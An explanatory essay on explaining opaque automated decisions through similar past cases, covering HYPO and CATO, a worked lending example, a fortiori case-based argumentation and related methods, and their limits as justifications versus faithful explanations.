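# Explaining opaque automated decisions from similar past cases

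## Background: opaque decisions, past cases and factors

Case-based explanation accounts for a decision by pointing to similar past decisions. Common-law lawyers routinely argue this way, and since the 1980s computer scientists have written programs that do something similar. The technique has drawn new interest because software now makes or shapes many decisions about credit, benefits and medical care, often in ways that the people affected cannot follow. An applicant who cannot find out how a lender's system arrived at a refusal may still be able to look at what happened to similar earlier applicants and infer which facts in her file probably led to the refusal. An explanation inferred from similar cases is a *reconstruction*.

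An *opaque system* is a decision system whose workings the person seeking an explanation cannot inspect or cannot understand. Opacity therefore depends on the person. A lender's engineers may have access to every parameter of a model that customers never see, and even the engineers may not understand a large neural network. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of the harm opacity can cause. The Dutch tax authorities used a black-box algorithm to build risk profiles of possible fraudsters, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. The authorities then demanded that the flagged families repay their benefits.

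Such a family would probably want to know the reasons for their own outcome rather than how the model works in general. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) distinguish the reasons for a particular outcome from the rules a system follows across all cases. They write that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? Past cases are an obvious place to look for an answer to the third question, and they may also help with the other two.

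Researchers disagree about what a reconstruction is worth. Some think past cases can justify a decision even if they reveal nothing about how the system made it. Others would choose the cases using weights taken from the system itself, so that the cases do reveal something about it. Still others accept only causal evidence, and some would replace the opaque system with the case-based method.

### The four steps

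All these methods represent cases, retrieve similar ones, compare them with the case at hand and infer factors from the comparison. The *case base* is the set of stored past cases, each with its outcome. The *focus case* is the case whose outcome needs explaining.

Representation means turning each file into a list of features that a person or program can compare. The choice of features affects which cases look similar. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon recalls a line of legal decisions that treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to an automobile, because all of them were dangerous but not visibly so. A program comparing raw facts would have missed this similarity.

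Retrieval then finds the past cases most similar to the focus case. A past case cited in an explanation is a *precedent*, whether or not it is legally binding. It usually helps to retrieve both the most similar case with the same outcome and the most similar case with a different one. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, call these the nearest hit and the nearest miss. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, point out that the legal rule of deciding like cases alike does not specify how to measure similarity, and that similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants.

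In *Arguing With Cases*, Bench-Capon (1997) compares two cases by sorting their features into four groups. When a lender argues for refusing a loan, these are the reasons to refuse that both applicants share, the reasons to grant that both share, the differences that make the focus case a stronger candidate for refusal than the precedent, and the differences that make it a weaker one. Only the last group gives the applicant grounds for saying that the precedent does not apply to her. For example, having more debt than an applicant the lender refused does not help her.

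The last and least mechanical step is to infer which features mattered. A feature is more likely to have mattered if the refused neighbours share it and the granted ones lack it, and less likely if it varies freely among the refused. Many programs skip this step and simply copy the outcome of the closest case, which Bench-Capon calls a gross simplification, prone to error and better described as case retrieval than as reasoning with cases.

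### Factors and dimensions in HYPO and CATO

Most of the vocabulary comes from two programs about American trade secret law, where a plaintiff company accuses a defendant of misappropriating confidential information. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built the earlier one, HYPO, at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) starts from the premise that a decision-maker decides a case because of some of its features and in spite of others. A decided case therefore shows that, in that combination, the features on the winning side outweighed those on the losing side.

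HYPO stores its legal knowledge in dimensions. A *dimension* is a feature that takes a range of values, with one end favouring one outcome and the other end the opposite. A feature's *tendency* is the outcome that it, or a higher value of it, favours. Each HYPO dimension has prerequisites that determine whether it applies to a case, a slot for the fact that varies, and a record of which direction favours which side. For the dimension on disclosed secrets, the slot holds the number of outsiders the plaintiff told, and a larger number weakens the plaintiff's case. The full program had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. By Bench-Capon's account, the dimensions took different kinds of values. Competitive advantage is continuous. Security measures have eight ranked levels, from minimal precautions up to non-disclosure agreements with employees. Bribery has effectively one value, since a bribe helps the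 plaintiff but the lack of one does not help the defendant.

In one of HYPO's worked examples, Crown Industries made a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors, disclosed details of it to outsiders, and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing the design. HYPO found that only the disclosure dimension applied in full. For Kawneer, it cited two precedents, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which plaintiffs who had disclosed their secrets lost. For Crown, it argued that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, while Crown had told only five (seven in the printed sample argument), and that the plaintiff in *Data General* had won after telling 6,000. For Kawneer, it then argued that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not. These three precedents narrow the likely ground of decision from disclosure alone to disclosure without a promise of confidentiality.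 The court that decided the real case also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

HYPO counted one precedent as closer to the focus case than another only if it shared all the dimensions that the other shared, plus at least one more. A precedent sharing three dimensions does not always rank above one sharing two, because the two may not both be among the three. This leaves many pairs of precedents unranked, which suits a program meant to find the best arguments for both sides. A refused applicant has a different need, and most later methods for explaining automated decisions use a numerical distance instead.

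Ashley later developed CATO with his student Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to argue from cases. CATO replaced dimensions with *factors*, patterns of fact that are either present or absent and tend to favour one outcome. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists all 26, thirteen for each side. Those favouring the plaintiff include bribing an employee, deception and security measures, and those favouring the defendant include disclosure to outsiders and information that a competitor could reverse-engineer. The absence of a factor does not generally favour the other side. Where it should, CATO needs a second factor, and the only such pair is "security measures" for the plaintiff and "no security measures" for the defendant. A case can have neither if the plaintiff took some precautions but too few to count in its favour.

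Factors make cases easy to compare, because each case becomes a set of factors and two cases differ only in the factors that one has and the other lacks. But this loses detail. Disclosure to five outsiders and disclosure to 100 both count as the same factor, so the reply that HYPO found for Crown against *Midland-Ross* is no longer available. Someone also has to decide in advance where along a range a fact starts to favour one side, which in HYPO was open to argument. In CATO a human analyst read the cases and assigned the factors, though programs can now attempt this from the text. The terms "dimension" and "factor" have caused enough confusion that Rissland and Ashley published *A note on dimensions and factors* (2002) to correct it. The simplest way to distinguish them is to treat a dimension as a factor that comes in degrees.

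CATO also added a hierarchy that groups factors under more abstract ones and, at the top, under the legal issues they bear on. The hierarchy helps determine whether a difference between two cases matters. For example, if the defendant used deception in a precedent and bribery in the focus case, a list of factors would show a mismatch. But both are improper means of getting the information, so one can substitute for the other.

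HYPO was designed to argue both sides of a dispute, and CATO to teach students to do the same. Neither was designed to explain a machine's output. The proposal to use their methods to explain opaque systems is more recent, and Bench-Capon describes two versions. One uses machine learning to assign factors to cases and then explains outcomes in terms of those factors. The other runs a case-based program in parallel with the machine-learning system and uses the case-based program's explanation.

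### A medical counterpart

Emergency doctors face a similar comparison problem when they decide whether to admit an infant with bronchiolitis, a common lung infection. In *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008) tested a program that predicts admission or discharge by matching a new patient to earlier ones on nine clinical features. The program prints the new patient's details beside those of the past patient who best supports the prediction.

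In the sample printout, the new infant is 1.2 months old and the past one 1.8. Several rows give both a yes-or-no threshold and the raw value. For example, neither infant had a respiratory rate over 60 after treatment, and the actual rates were 42 and 38. The reader therefore sees the factor and the dimension together, and how far each infant was from the threshold. The program recommends admission and lists as support that the past patient was older and had responded better to treatment. The argument is that if that child needed admission, the new one does too. But the past patient also had moderate retractions (the chest drawing in with each breath) before treatment and the new one had none, which counts against admission, so a doctor has to weigh the differences on both sides.

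This program is itself case-based, so the patients it shows come from the same database that produced its prediction. With an opaque system, that link is missing because someone retrieves the similar cases after the decision, using a similarity measure they chose. The system itself may not have compared cases at all.

### Three past loans

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debt and job tenure, each scaled from 0 to 1, and refuses applicant F. Its records contain three earlier applicants.

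| Case | Income | Debt | Job tenure | Outcome | Squared distance from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (focus case) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | refused | – |
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | refused | 0.165 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | granted | 0.090 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 | refused | 0.095 |

The last column comes from a standard measure, the weighted squared distance. For each feature, take the difference between the two cases, square it, multiply by a weight for that feature, and add up the results:

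d²(F, X) = Σᵢ wᵢ (Fᵢ − Xᵢ)²

Here i runs over the features and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. With every weight set to 1, the distance from F to C is 0.30² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.095. B differs from F only in debt, so its distance is 0.30² = 0.090. A's distance is 0.165, of which 0.160 comes from the gap in tenure. Scaling the features first keeps income from dominating the distance just because its raw values are larger.

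With equal weights, the square root of this sum is the Euclidean distance, and taking the root never changes the ranking. Medical studies use similar measures. Of the 18 studies reviewed in *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, twelve measured similarity by some kind of distance, and five of those used Euclidean distance. Bridge and Cummins use absolute differences instead of squares, which penalises a single large gap less. Both measures rank these three cases in the order B, C, A. The choice of weights matters more than the choice between these measures, and different weights can put another case first.

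The nearest refused case is C. Both C and F had high debt and short tenure, and C was refused despite a much higher income. This suggests that high debt and short tenure led to the refusal, and that low income was not necessary.

Comparing F with B gives a narrower answer. Both had the same income and the same short tenure, but B had half as much debt and got the loan. Debt is therefore the only recorded feature that can explain the different outcomes.

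Case A is some evidence that the lender refused F because of debt alone, rather than debt and short tenure together, since it also refused A, who had three times F's tenure and slightly less debt. But three cases are too few to be sure. Short tenure might count against an applicant only when debt is high, or the lender might have considered something missing from the table, such as a missed payment. The closest case, B, had the opposite outcome to F, so a program that copied the closest case's outcome would wrongly predict that F got the loan, while a majority vote among all three would predict the refusal.

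### What the explainer has access to

How much the contrast with B proves depends on where B's outcome came from. Lowering F's debt to 0.30 would make its three recorded features identical to B's. If the same system decided both applications, used only these features and did not change in between, then with half the debt F would have received the same outcome as B. Whether anyone can establish those conditions depends on how much access they have to the system.

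Many explainers have only an archive of decisions on past applicants. These decisions may come from several versions of the system, and loan officers may have made some of them by hand. If the lender tightened its debt limit after approving B, the comparison with B is misleading.

Access to the training data reveals the examples the system learned from, but not what the system decides. The outcome recorded for B in a training set might be an old loan officer's decision or whether the borrower repaid, and the finished system might well refuse B.

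Someone who can query the system does not have to rely on a suitable past case. They can submit F's application with the debt lowered in small steps and note where refusal turns into approval. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe LORE, a method that works this way. It needs only inputs and outputs, and it produces a rule for the decision and changes to the input that would have reversed it.

An analyst with access to the system's internals can read its parameters and calculate how strongly each feature affected the result for F. The analyst can then derive the weights in the distance formula from the system instead of guessing them.

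A person can have one of these kinds of access without having another. A researcher may be able to query a commercial model without seeing any past decisions, and a regulator may hold ten years of decisions but be unable to run the model. The refused applicant often has only her own file and a letter.

### Justification, faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

A reconstruction can justify a decision without showing how the system reached it. The lender might defend its refusal of F by citing C, who had a similar debt and a better income and was also refused. This is a *justification*, an argument that the outcome is acceptable whether or not the system reached it that way. It can be a good argument even if the system refused F because of her postcode.

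*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the system actually computed. If the system based its decision on a postcode, an explanation that cites debt is unfaithful. Faithful explanations are easily confused with justifications. Doshi-Velez and colleagues first say that people asking about a decision generally want the "reasons or justifications" for it, and then define an explanation as a description of how the decision-maker got from its inputs to its conclusion. An unfaithful justification fits the first wording but not the second. They also note that people are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their own decisions, so human explanations can be unfaithful too.

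*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. Bridge and Cummins measured it using data on 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs whom a breathalyser had classed as over or under the driving limit. They showed 30 staff and students a case, the program's correct verdict and two possible precedents, and asked which precedent better convinced them of the verdict. One of their methods looks for a precedent near the boundary between the two outcomes, such as someone who drank less than the person being judged and was still over the limit. In 27 of 30 comparisons, people preferred its choice to that of an earlier method built on expert-defined measures. But the program had reached its verdicts by a vote among the three most similar drinkers, and the convincing precedent might not be one of them. An explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful to how the decision was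 made, even when the decision process is fully visible.

*Agreement* is how often a simpler stand-in model gives the same outputs as the opaque system. For example, the rule "refuse whenever debt exceeds 0.50" reproduces all four outcomes in the table, so its agreement on those cases is perfect. But the lender's system could actually be subtracting a fifth of tenure from debt and refusing anyone who scores above 0.35. That formula gives the same four outcomes, but it uses tenure in every one. The simple rule would refuse an applicant with a debt of 0.52 and the longest tenure on the scale, while the lender's system would give that applicant a score of 0.32 and approve them.

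## The view that precedents can justify a decision without showing how it was made

When a lender cites applicant C to defend its refusal of F, the defence does not depend on how the lender's system works. Prakken and Ratsma (2022) formalise this kind of defence in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. They assume that the person explaining a decision cannot look inside the system, but can see its training data and its output for a given input, and knows which outcome each feature tends to favour. The method takes the system's outcome as given and works out the assumptions under which past cases would justify it.

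In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) develop the method further and call it a fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA). They use "justifications" for explanations produced without access to the model, and say that these "do not explain the actual behaviour of the model".

Prakken and Ratsma settle for justification alone for a practical reason. They think that when a system is opaque, an outsider can only argue about the outcome in a way that people in the field would recognise, and lawyers already have a way of arguing from cases.

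### When a precedent forces an outcome

AF-CBA builds on a theory of precedent by the philosopher John Horty. The theory's central idea is a fortiori reasoning, which holds that if a weak case succeeded, a stronger one should too. In Horty's *result model*, a new case must get the same outcome as a precedent if every difference between them leaves the new case at least as strong for that outcome.

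For cases made up of factors, write s for an outcome and t for the opposite one, and let Xˢ be the factors in case X that favour s. Then case Y is at least as strong for s as case X when

Xˢ ⊆ Yˢ and Yᵗ ⊆ Xᵗ

Y has every factor for s that X has, and no factor against s that X lacks. When cases have dimensions, Y must be at least as favourable to s as X on every one.

The three past loans show how this differs from looking for the nearest case. If low income, high debt and short job tenure all favour refusal, then A forces the refusal of F, because the lender refused A and F has a lower income, more debt and a shorter tenure. C does not force a refusal, because F has slightly less debt than C. B does not force an approval, because F has twice B's debt. Yet A was the furthest of the three from F, mainly because F's tenure is shorter, which only strengthens the case for refusing F.

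Horty also has a *reason model*, which Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) distinguish from the result model in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*. In the result model, a decision shows only that all the winning side's factors together outweighed all the losing side's. In the reason model, the judge picks out some of the winning side's factors as the reason for the decision, and those alone outweigh the losing side's. If a judge names deception as the reason a plaintiff won, the decision can bind a later court even when the new plaintiff took no security measures. The result model is the natural choice for opaque systems because their past outputs usually come without stated reasons.

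Liu and colleagues also restate a fortiori reasoning as a property of classifiers. A classifier has this property if adding factors for the outcome it reached, or removing factors against it, never changes its decision. A trained system is not guaranteed to have this property. For example, a lender's model might approve one applicant and refuse another who is better on every recorded feature.

### Two precedents that settle nothing

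Prakken and Ratsma illustrate the method with six of the trade secret factors from CATO, two precedents and one new case.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | deceived, measures | obtainable-elsewhere, disclosed | plaintiff wins |
| c2 | bribed | obtainable-elsewhere, disclosed | defendant wins |
| New case | bribed, measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | to be explained |

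Precedent c1 forces a win for the plaintiff in any case that has both deception and security measures, and no factors for the defendant beyond the two in c1. The new case meets neither condition, because the defendant bribed an employee but did not deceive the plaintiff, and the product is reverse-engineerable, unlike the one in c1.

Precedent c2 forces a win for the defendant in any case where the information was obtainable elsewhere, the plaintiff had disclosed it, and no factor other than bribery favours the plaintiff. The new case also fails two of these conditions, because the information was not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had taken security measures. So a court could decide for the plaintiff or the defendant without contradicting either precedent. Prakken and Ratsma suppose that the plaintiff won.

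To justify it, the method first needs the set of *relevant differences* between each precedent c and the focus case f, written D(c, f). Let pro(c) be the factors that favour the outcome c actually had, and con(c) the factors that oppose it. If c and f have the same outcome, then

D(c, f) = (pro(c) \ pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) \ con(c))

where the backslash means "without". These are the supporting factors that the focus case lacks and the opposing factors that it adds. For c1 the set is {deceived, reverse-engineerable}. It leaves out the bribery, which is new but helps the plaintiff, and it leaves out the fact that the information was obtainable elsewhere in c1 but not in the new case, since that helps the plaintiff too. This is the group of differences that Bench-Capon's comparison singled out as the only grounds for rejecting a precedent.

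If c and f have opposite outcomes, the formula becomes

D(c, f) = (pro(f) \ con(c)) ∪ (pro(c) \ con(f))

and collects whatever stops c from forcing its own outcome on the focus case. For c2 it gives {measures, obtainable-elsewhere}. Under either formula, an empty set means that the precedent forces its outcome.

### The argument game

The next step is a game between a proponent, who defends the system's outcome, and an opponent, who attacks it. A program can play both sides. The rules come from abstract argumentation, a theory by Phan Minh Dung that represents arguments only by which ones attack which. The opponent must attack the proponent's last move. The proponent must reply with a move that attacks the opponent's last move and is not attacked by it. A player with no move left loses.

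The proponent opens by citing a *best precedent*, which is a case with the same outcome as the focus case. It must also differ from the focus case as little as possible, in the sense that no other case with that outcome has only some of the same relevant differences. Here the best precedent is c1, because it is the only case the plaintiff won.

The opponent can now distinguish the precedent in two ways, by pointing out that the new case lacks the deception that helped the plaintiff in c1 or that the new product is reverse-engineerable. The opponent can also cite c2 as a counterexample. Prakken and Ratsma prove that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both have relevant differences with the new case, neither set of differences contains the other. Therefore, when no precedent forces an outcome, the opponent can cite any precedent that went the other way.

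The proponent answers the first two attacks by *downplaying* the difference. There are two ways of doing this for each.

| Opponent's attack | Proponent's reply | What the reply assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No deception in the new case | Bribery substitutes for deception | Both are questionable ways to get a secret |
| No deception in the new case | The absence of "obtainable-elsewhere" cancels the loss | The defendant's loss of that factor makes up for the plaintiff's loss of deception |
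| Product is reverse-engineerable | This substitutes for "obtainable-elsewhere" | In both situations the information was available to others |
| Product is reverse-engineerable | Bribery cancels it | Bribery makes up for the new factor against the plaintiff |

The rules require a one-way attack, but c1 and c2 attack each other, so the proponent cannot answer c2 by citing c1 again. Instead, the proponent *transforms* c1 by applying the downplaying moves to it. Replacing deception with bribery, and then obtainable-elsewhere with reverse-engineerable, gives a case with bribery, measures, reverse-engineerable and disclosed. This invented precedent has exactly the same factors as the new case, so there are no relevant differences between them. If it were in the case base, it would force a win for the plaintiff, so c2 no longer counts as a counterexample. The opponent has no reply, and the proponent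 wins.

The explanation is the whole tree of attacks and replies. It shows that the plaintiff's win follows from c1 if bribery supports the plaintiff as strongly as deception does, and if a reverse-engineerable product hurts the plaintiff no more than information obtainable elsewhere. Someone who rejects either assumption can identify where the argument fails. The proponent could also have used the two cancelling replies, which lead to the same invented precedent but rest on different assumptions. A reader who sees only one tree might therefore reject the outcome even though there is a better argument for it.

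Prakken and Ratsma call their model "top-level" because it does not specify which substitutions and cancellations are acceptable. Someone has to supply that information. CATO's hierarchy of factors could support the substitutions, since it groups bribery and deception together. Cancellations could rest on a ranking of values, such as one that places honesty above economic competition. Without this information, the replies are unsupported claims that a difference does not matter.

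With dimensions, the game needs fewer kinds of move. The opponent plays one *Worse* move that lists every dimension on which the focus case is weaker than the precedent, and the proponent answers with one *Compensates* move that lists dimensions on which the focus case is stronger. Suppose the plaintiff in c1 had told 20 outsiders and restricted entry by visitors, while the plaintiff in the focus case told ten and only controlled access to its premises. The weaker security is now one of the relevant differences, although both cases had the same "measures" factor in the version without dimensions. The proponent can reply that having told fewer people compensates. HYPO made the same kind of argument for Crown.

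### Why every prediction gets a justification

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can win the game for any outcome the system produces, provided two conditions hold. First, there must be at least one *citable* precedent, meaning a past case with the same outcome that shares with the focus case at least one factor favouring that outcome. (With dimensions, the focus case must be at least as favourable to the outcome as the precedent on at least one of them.) Second, the proponent must have a reply to every distinction. The method makes this easy by allowing the compensating set to be empty. When it is empty, the proponent in effect concedes that the focus case is weaker than the precedent and that nothing makes up for this, but maintains that the outcome should be the same.

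The lender's system might refuse a new applicant, G, with an income of 0.70, a debt of 0.25 and a tenure of 0.60. She has a higher income, less debt and a longer tenure than B, who got a loan, so B forces an approval. The proponent of the refusal can still cite A, because G has the same tenure as A and that is enough. The opponent replies that G has a higher income and less debt than A. G is no stronger a candidate for refusal than A on any dimension, so the proponent plays an empty compensation. When the opponent cites B, the proponent transforms A into a refused applicant identical to G by giving it G's income and debt, and wins again.

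Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but argue that it shows the user what accepting the outcome would involve. In this example, the lender would have to accept refusing a better applicant than one it approved. In Horty's terms, the refusal makes the case base *inconsistent* because it now contains two cases with opposite outcomes, although one is at least as strong as the other for the outcome it did not get.

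This defence works if the reader sees and understands the empty compensation, but not if the lender tells G only that a past case justifies her refusal. The method would have produced a past case whatever the system had decided, so the existence of a justification is no evidence that a decision was acceptable. The reader has to look at what the justification required. F's refusal followed from A without any compensation, while G's required the lender to ignore two differences and contradict its treatment of B.

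Empty compensations can also be hard to spot. In an example from Peters and colleagues, a telecoms company predicts that a customer, Charlie, will stay, and the proponent cites Alice, who stayed. According to their table, the two differ only in that Alice received a gift and Charlie did not. In the sample dialogue, the proponent replies that Charlie's attendance at a recent event compensates for this difference. This reads like a real point in Charlie's favour, but Alice attended too. Under Prakken and Ratsma's definition, a value can compensate only if it is strictly better than the precedent's, so the only reply available is the empty one.

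Peters, Bex and Prakken later drop the guarantee for cases where AF-CBA itself predicts outcomes, calling it "neither necessary nor desirable" in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026). In this version, the proponent may compensate only when the focus case's strengths outweigh its weaknesses under a stated ranking, so some cases have no justification for either outcome. They regard this as informative because it shows that the precedents cannot settle the matter. It seems no less informative to someone whose case another system decided. G would learn more from being told that no past case supports the refusal than from a tree that ends in a win for the lender.

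### Contradictory archives and archives of predictions

Real case bases are often inconsistent before anyone adds a new case. People who label data make mistakes, decision-makers disagree, and the recorded features may omit something that mattered. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a legal example in which two conflicting precedents force opposite outcomes on a third case, so the factors alone cannot settle it. When precedents conflict like this in AF-CBA, both sides can cite one that has no relevant differences from the new case, and the proponent wins only through an empty compensation.

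Peters and colleagues deal with this by preferring precedents that the rest of the case base supports. They call this support *authoritativeness*. In its simplest form it is

α(c) = a / (a + b)

where a is the number of cases that had the same outcome as c and are at least as strong for it, counting c itself, and b is the number that are at least as strong for it but had the opposite outcome. In the lender's records, A has a score of 1, because nobody with a weaker application than A got a loan. If the lender had approved one applicant with a lower income, more debt and a shorter tenure than A, the score would fall to 1/2. The claim behind a citation of A would then change from "applicants like this are always refused" to "applicants like this are sometimes refused".

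The version they recommend also considers how large *a* is relative to the whole case base, so that a common kind of case ranks above an isolated one. They tested it on 6,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset about whether convicted people reoffended. The change reduced the number of instances in which a best precedent forced the opposite outcome on a focus case from 492,176 to zero. But the contradictory records are still in the data, and a reader who sees only a well-supported precedent may never learn about them. The change also left an average of about 287 best precedents per case, so choosing which one to show remains largely arbitrary.

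Peters and colleagues' other change is to build the case base from the classifier's own earlier predictions when users cannot see its training data. This was the situation at the Netherlands National Police, where Peters works and where some employees could use a classifier but could not see its training data for privacy reasons. Peters and colleagues tested the approach on records of 7,032 telecoms customers, training a classifier on half of them and adding its predictions for the other half to the case base one at a time. The game behaved much as it did with the original labels, but with fewer contradictions, probably because the classifier had given some of the exceptional customers the expected outcome.

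When the precedents are earlier predictions rather than training labels, they record what the system itself did. Peters and colleagues see this as an advantage because it brings the justifications closer to the classifier. The danger is that AF-CBA can cite old errors to justify new ones. If a lender's system wrongly refuses people with short tenure, for example, those refusals become precedents for refusing others like them. Peters and colleagues leave open whether it is better to justify a mistake with correctly labelled precedents or with precedents from the system that made it, but they say that users should always know which kind they are seeing.

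### Precedents without tendencies

*Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) introduced the idea of explaining an outcome through an argument game. Its method also represents cases as sets of factors, but does not record which outcome a factor favours. It begins with a default outcome, which applies when nothing is known about a case. One past case attacks another if it had the opposite outcome and contains all the other's factors plus at least one more. If several cases qualify, only those with the fewest extra factors attack, so a case with unnecessary detail does not displace a simpler one. The new case attacks every past case that has a factor the new one lacks. If the default survives these attacks, the new case gets the default outcome.

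In one example, Bob wants to know whether he can rent out his spare room for £800 to £900 a month. The room is small and has an en-suite bathroom, the flat is open-plan, and the building has a gym. The default answer is yes. A past case of a small room that rented for a price outside the range attacks the default. A past case of a small en-suite room that rented within the range attacks that case, and no other case attacks the en-suite one. The answer is therefore yes, and this chain of cases is the explanation. If the records also contain a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat that rented outside the range, that case attacks the en-suite one and the answer becomes no.

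The explanations can also suggest what to change. In another example, Alice wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. A similar room rented for that much, but the method sets it aside because it had high-speed internet and hers doesn't. She can see that installing it might get her the rent she wants.

Prakken and Ratsma object that Čyras and colleagues' method discards useful precedents. Suppose a plaintiff won despite having disclosed the secret, and a new plaintiff's case is the same except that the new plaintiff did not disclose it. The old case is an excellent precedent for the new plaintiff, but the method discards it because it has a factor that the new case lacks. The method also misses some contradictions. It counts a case base as inconsistent only if two cases have identical factors and opposite outcomes, so it would count the lender's treatment of B and G as consistent.

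In the trade secret example, the outcome depends on the default. The new case involves no deception, so it attacks c1, and its information could not be obtained elsewhere, so it attacks c2. With both precedents defeated, the 2016 method decides for whichever side is the default. This is a reasonable way to handle a case that the precedents leave open, but the parties learn very little from the explanation about why one of them won.

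Yet some features have no fixed tendency. In Bob's example, "no" covers rents both below £800 and above £900, so an en-suite bathroom might bring a cheap room into the range and push an expensive one out of it. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge a similar problem in medicine, where both low and high blood pressure can indicate disease. Their method cannot represent such features, or factors that favour an outcome only when another factor is present. It gets stronger arguments from precedents by assuming that each feature always has the same tendency. Where that assumption is false, a precedent may appear to force an outcome when it does not.

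Later researchers have kept the tendency-free approach while fixing other problems with it. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) points out that some past cases are left out of the debate because attacks run only between cases with minimal differences. It lets cases with the same outcome support each other so that the excluded cases can contribute.

The two methods also differ in what they explain. Čyras and colleagues' method works out the outcome, so its chain of cases shows how it reached that outcome. AF-CBA receives the outcome from another system, and its game does not influence that outcome.

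### Justification without the dialogue

The argument game looks elaborate, but it does less work than it seems to. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, show that one can state the same method without any players or moves. They define a *justification relation* between cases as any relation that includes forcing. A precedent p justifies the outcome of f if p forces it, or if the values on which f is better compensate for the values on which f is worse:

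p ⊑ f if and only if p ⪯ f or SC(B, W)

Here p ⪯ f means that p forces the outcome of f, B and W are the better and worse values of f, and SC is whatever rule determines when some values compensate for others. The proponent provably has a winning strategy starting from p exactly when p ⊑ f. An explanation is then a best precedent that justifies the outcome.

Everything beyond forcing depends on SC. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that Prakken and Ratsma allowed all compensations in their running example and experiments. The justification relation then excludes nothing, and every best precedent counts as an explanation.

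They suggest some requirements for a more demanding rule. One is that if some advantages compensate for a weakness, adding more advantages should not undo that. A less obvious one is that compensation should depend on the size of the weakness. Suppose a person aged 45 with four prior offences received a high-risk rating in a precedent, and the new case is a person aged 50 with five. Being older counts against a high-risk rating, but a gap of five years seems small enough for the extra offence to compensate. If the person in the precedent had been 20, the gap would be 30 years, and the compensation would be much less convincing. The original method cannot distinguish these situations because its rule uses only the values of the new case. Van Woerkom and colleagues therefore define justification on whole cases, so that the rule can account for the size of the gap.

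They also narrow the choice of precedents by first minimising the number of dimensions on which the focus case is worse than the precedent, then maximising the number on which the two cases are identical. On the three datasets that Prakken and Ratsma used, this reduced the average number of best precedents from 76–106 to 2–6.

### Grounds for criticising a system

Prakken and Ratsma's method shows how a different and more interpretable model can justify a prediction. They acknowledge its main limitation, which is that the explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". Better precedents or a stricter compensation rule would not change this, because the method never examines how the system got from the input to the output.

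They still think the explanation is useful because it gives people grounds to criticise the system. Machine-learning systems are rarely right all the time. When a system's output differs from the outcome the precedents force, either the system or the argumentation model may be wrong, and the user can see what they would have to believe to side with the system. G does not need to know how the lender's model works to object that it refused her and approved B. The lender would have to explain the difference, perhaps by producing a fact missing from the records, or reconsider.

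Van Woerkom and colleagues, who include Prakken, are more cautious. They warn that if the rules for forcing, compensation and citation do not match the system's real reasons, a justification is at high risk of becoming a "rationalization". But the original method was designed to work without access to the system's internals, and a person without that access cannot check the match directly. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the underlying theory as a way to analyse how machine-learning systems draw on training data, or how they should. The case for AF-CBA is much stronger if the theory is about how systems should use the data, because whether a lender should treat G at least as well as B depends on the two applicants and not on the model's internals.

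But this kind of criticism can only detect outcomes that the precedents do not support, so it misses bad reasons for outcomes that they do support. If the lender's system refused F because of her postcode, A would still force the refusal. AF-CBA would cite A, the opponent would have no reply, and the explanation would not mention the postcode.

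## The view that cases chosen with the system's own weights can represent its reasoning

An analyst who can query the lender's system can test for the postcode problem. If postcode is one of the inputs, she can resubmit F's application with a different postcode and see whether the score changes. If it does, she can give postcode weight when she searches for similar past applicants, and the cases she finds will then reflect the system as well as the records.

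A more ambitious view of reconstruction is that cases chosen with the opaque system's own weights can represent its reasoning. Supporters argue that retrieval that weights each feature as the system does will find the cases the system treats as similar. They take what those cases share with the focus case as evidence of what the system relied on. Getting the weights requires more access than AF-CBA does, because the analyst needs the system's training data and must be able either to query the system freely or to read its internals.

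### Estimating the weights by querying the system

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, describe a method that works with any model that accepts queries. Earlier researchers had tried to explain neural networks by extracting rules or decision trees that imitate them. Nugent and Cunningham object that a readable set of rules misses much of what a complex network does, while an accurate one is too complicated to read. They cite work in which the extracted model kept only 60% of the improvement from combining several models. But a past case is equally easy to read however complicated the system is.

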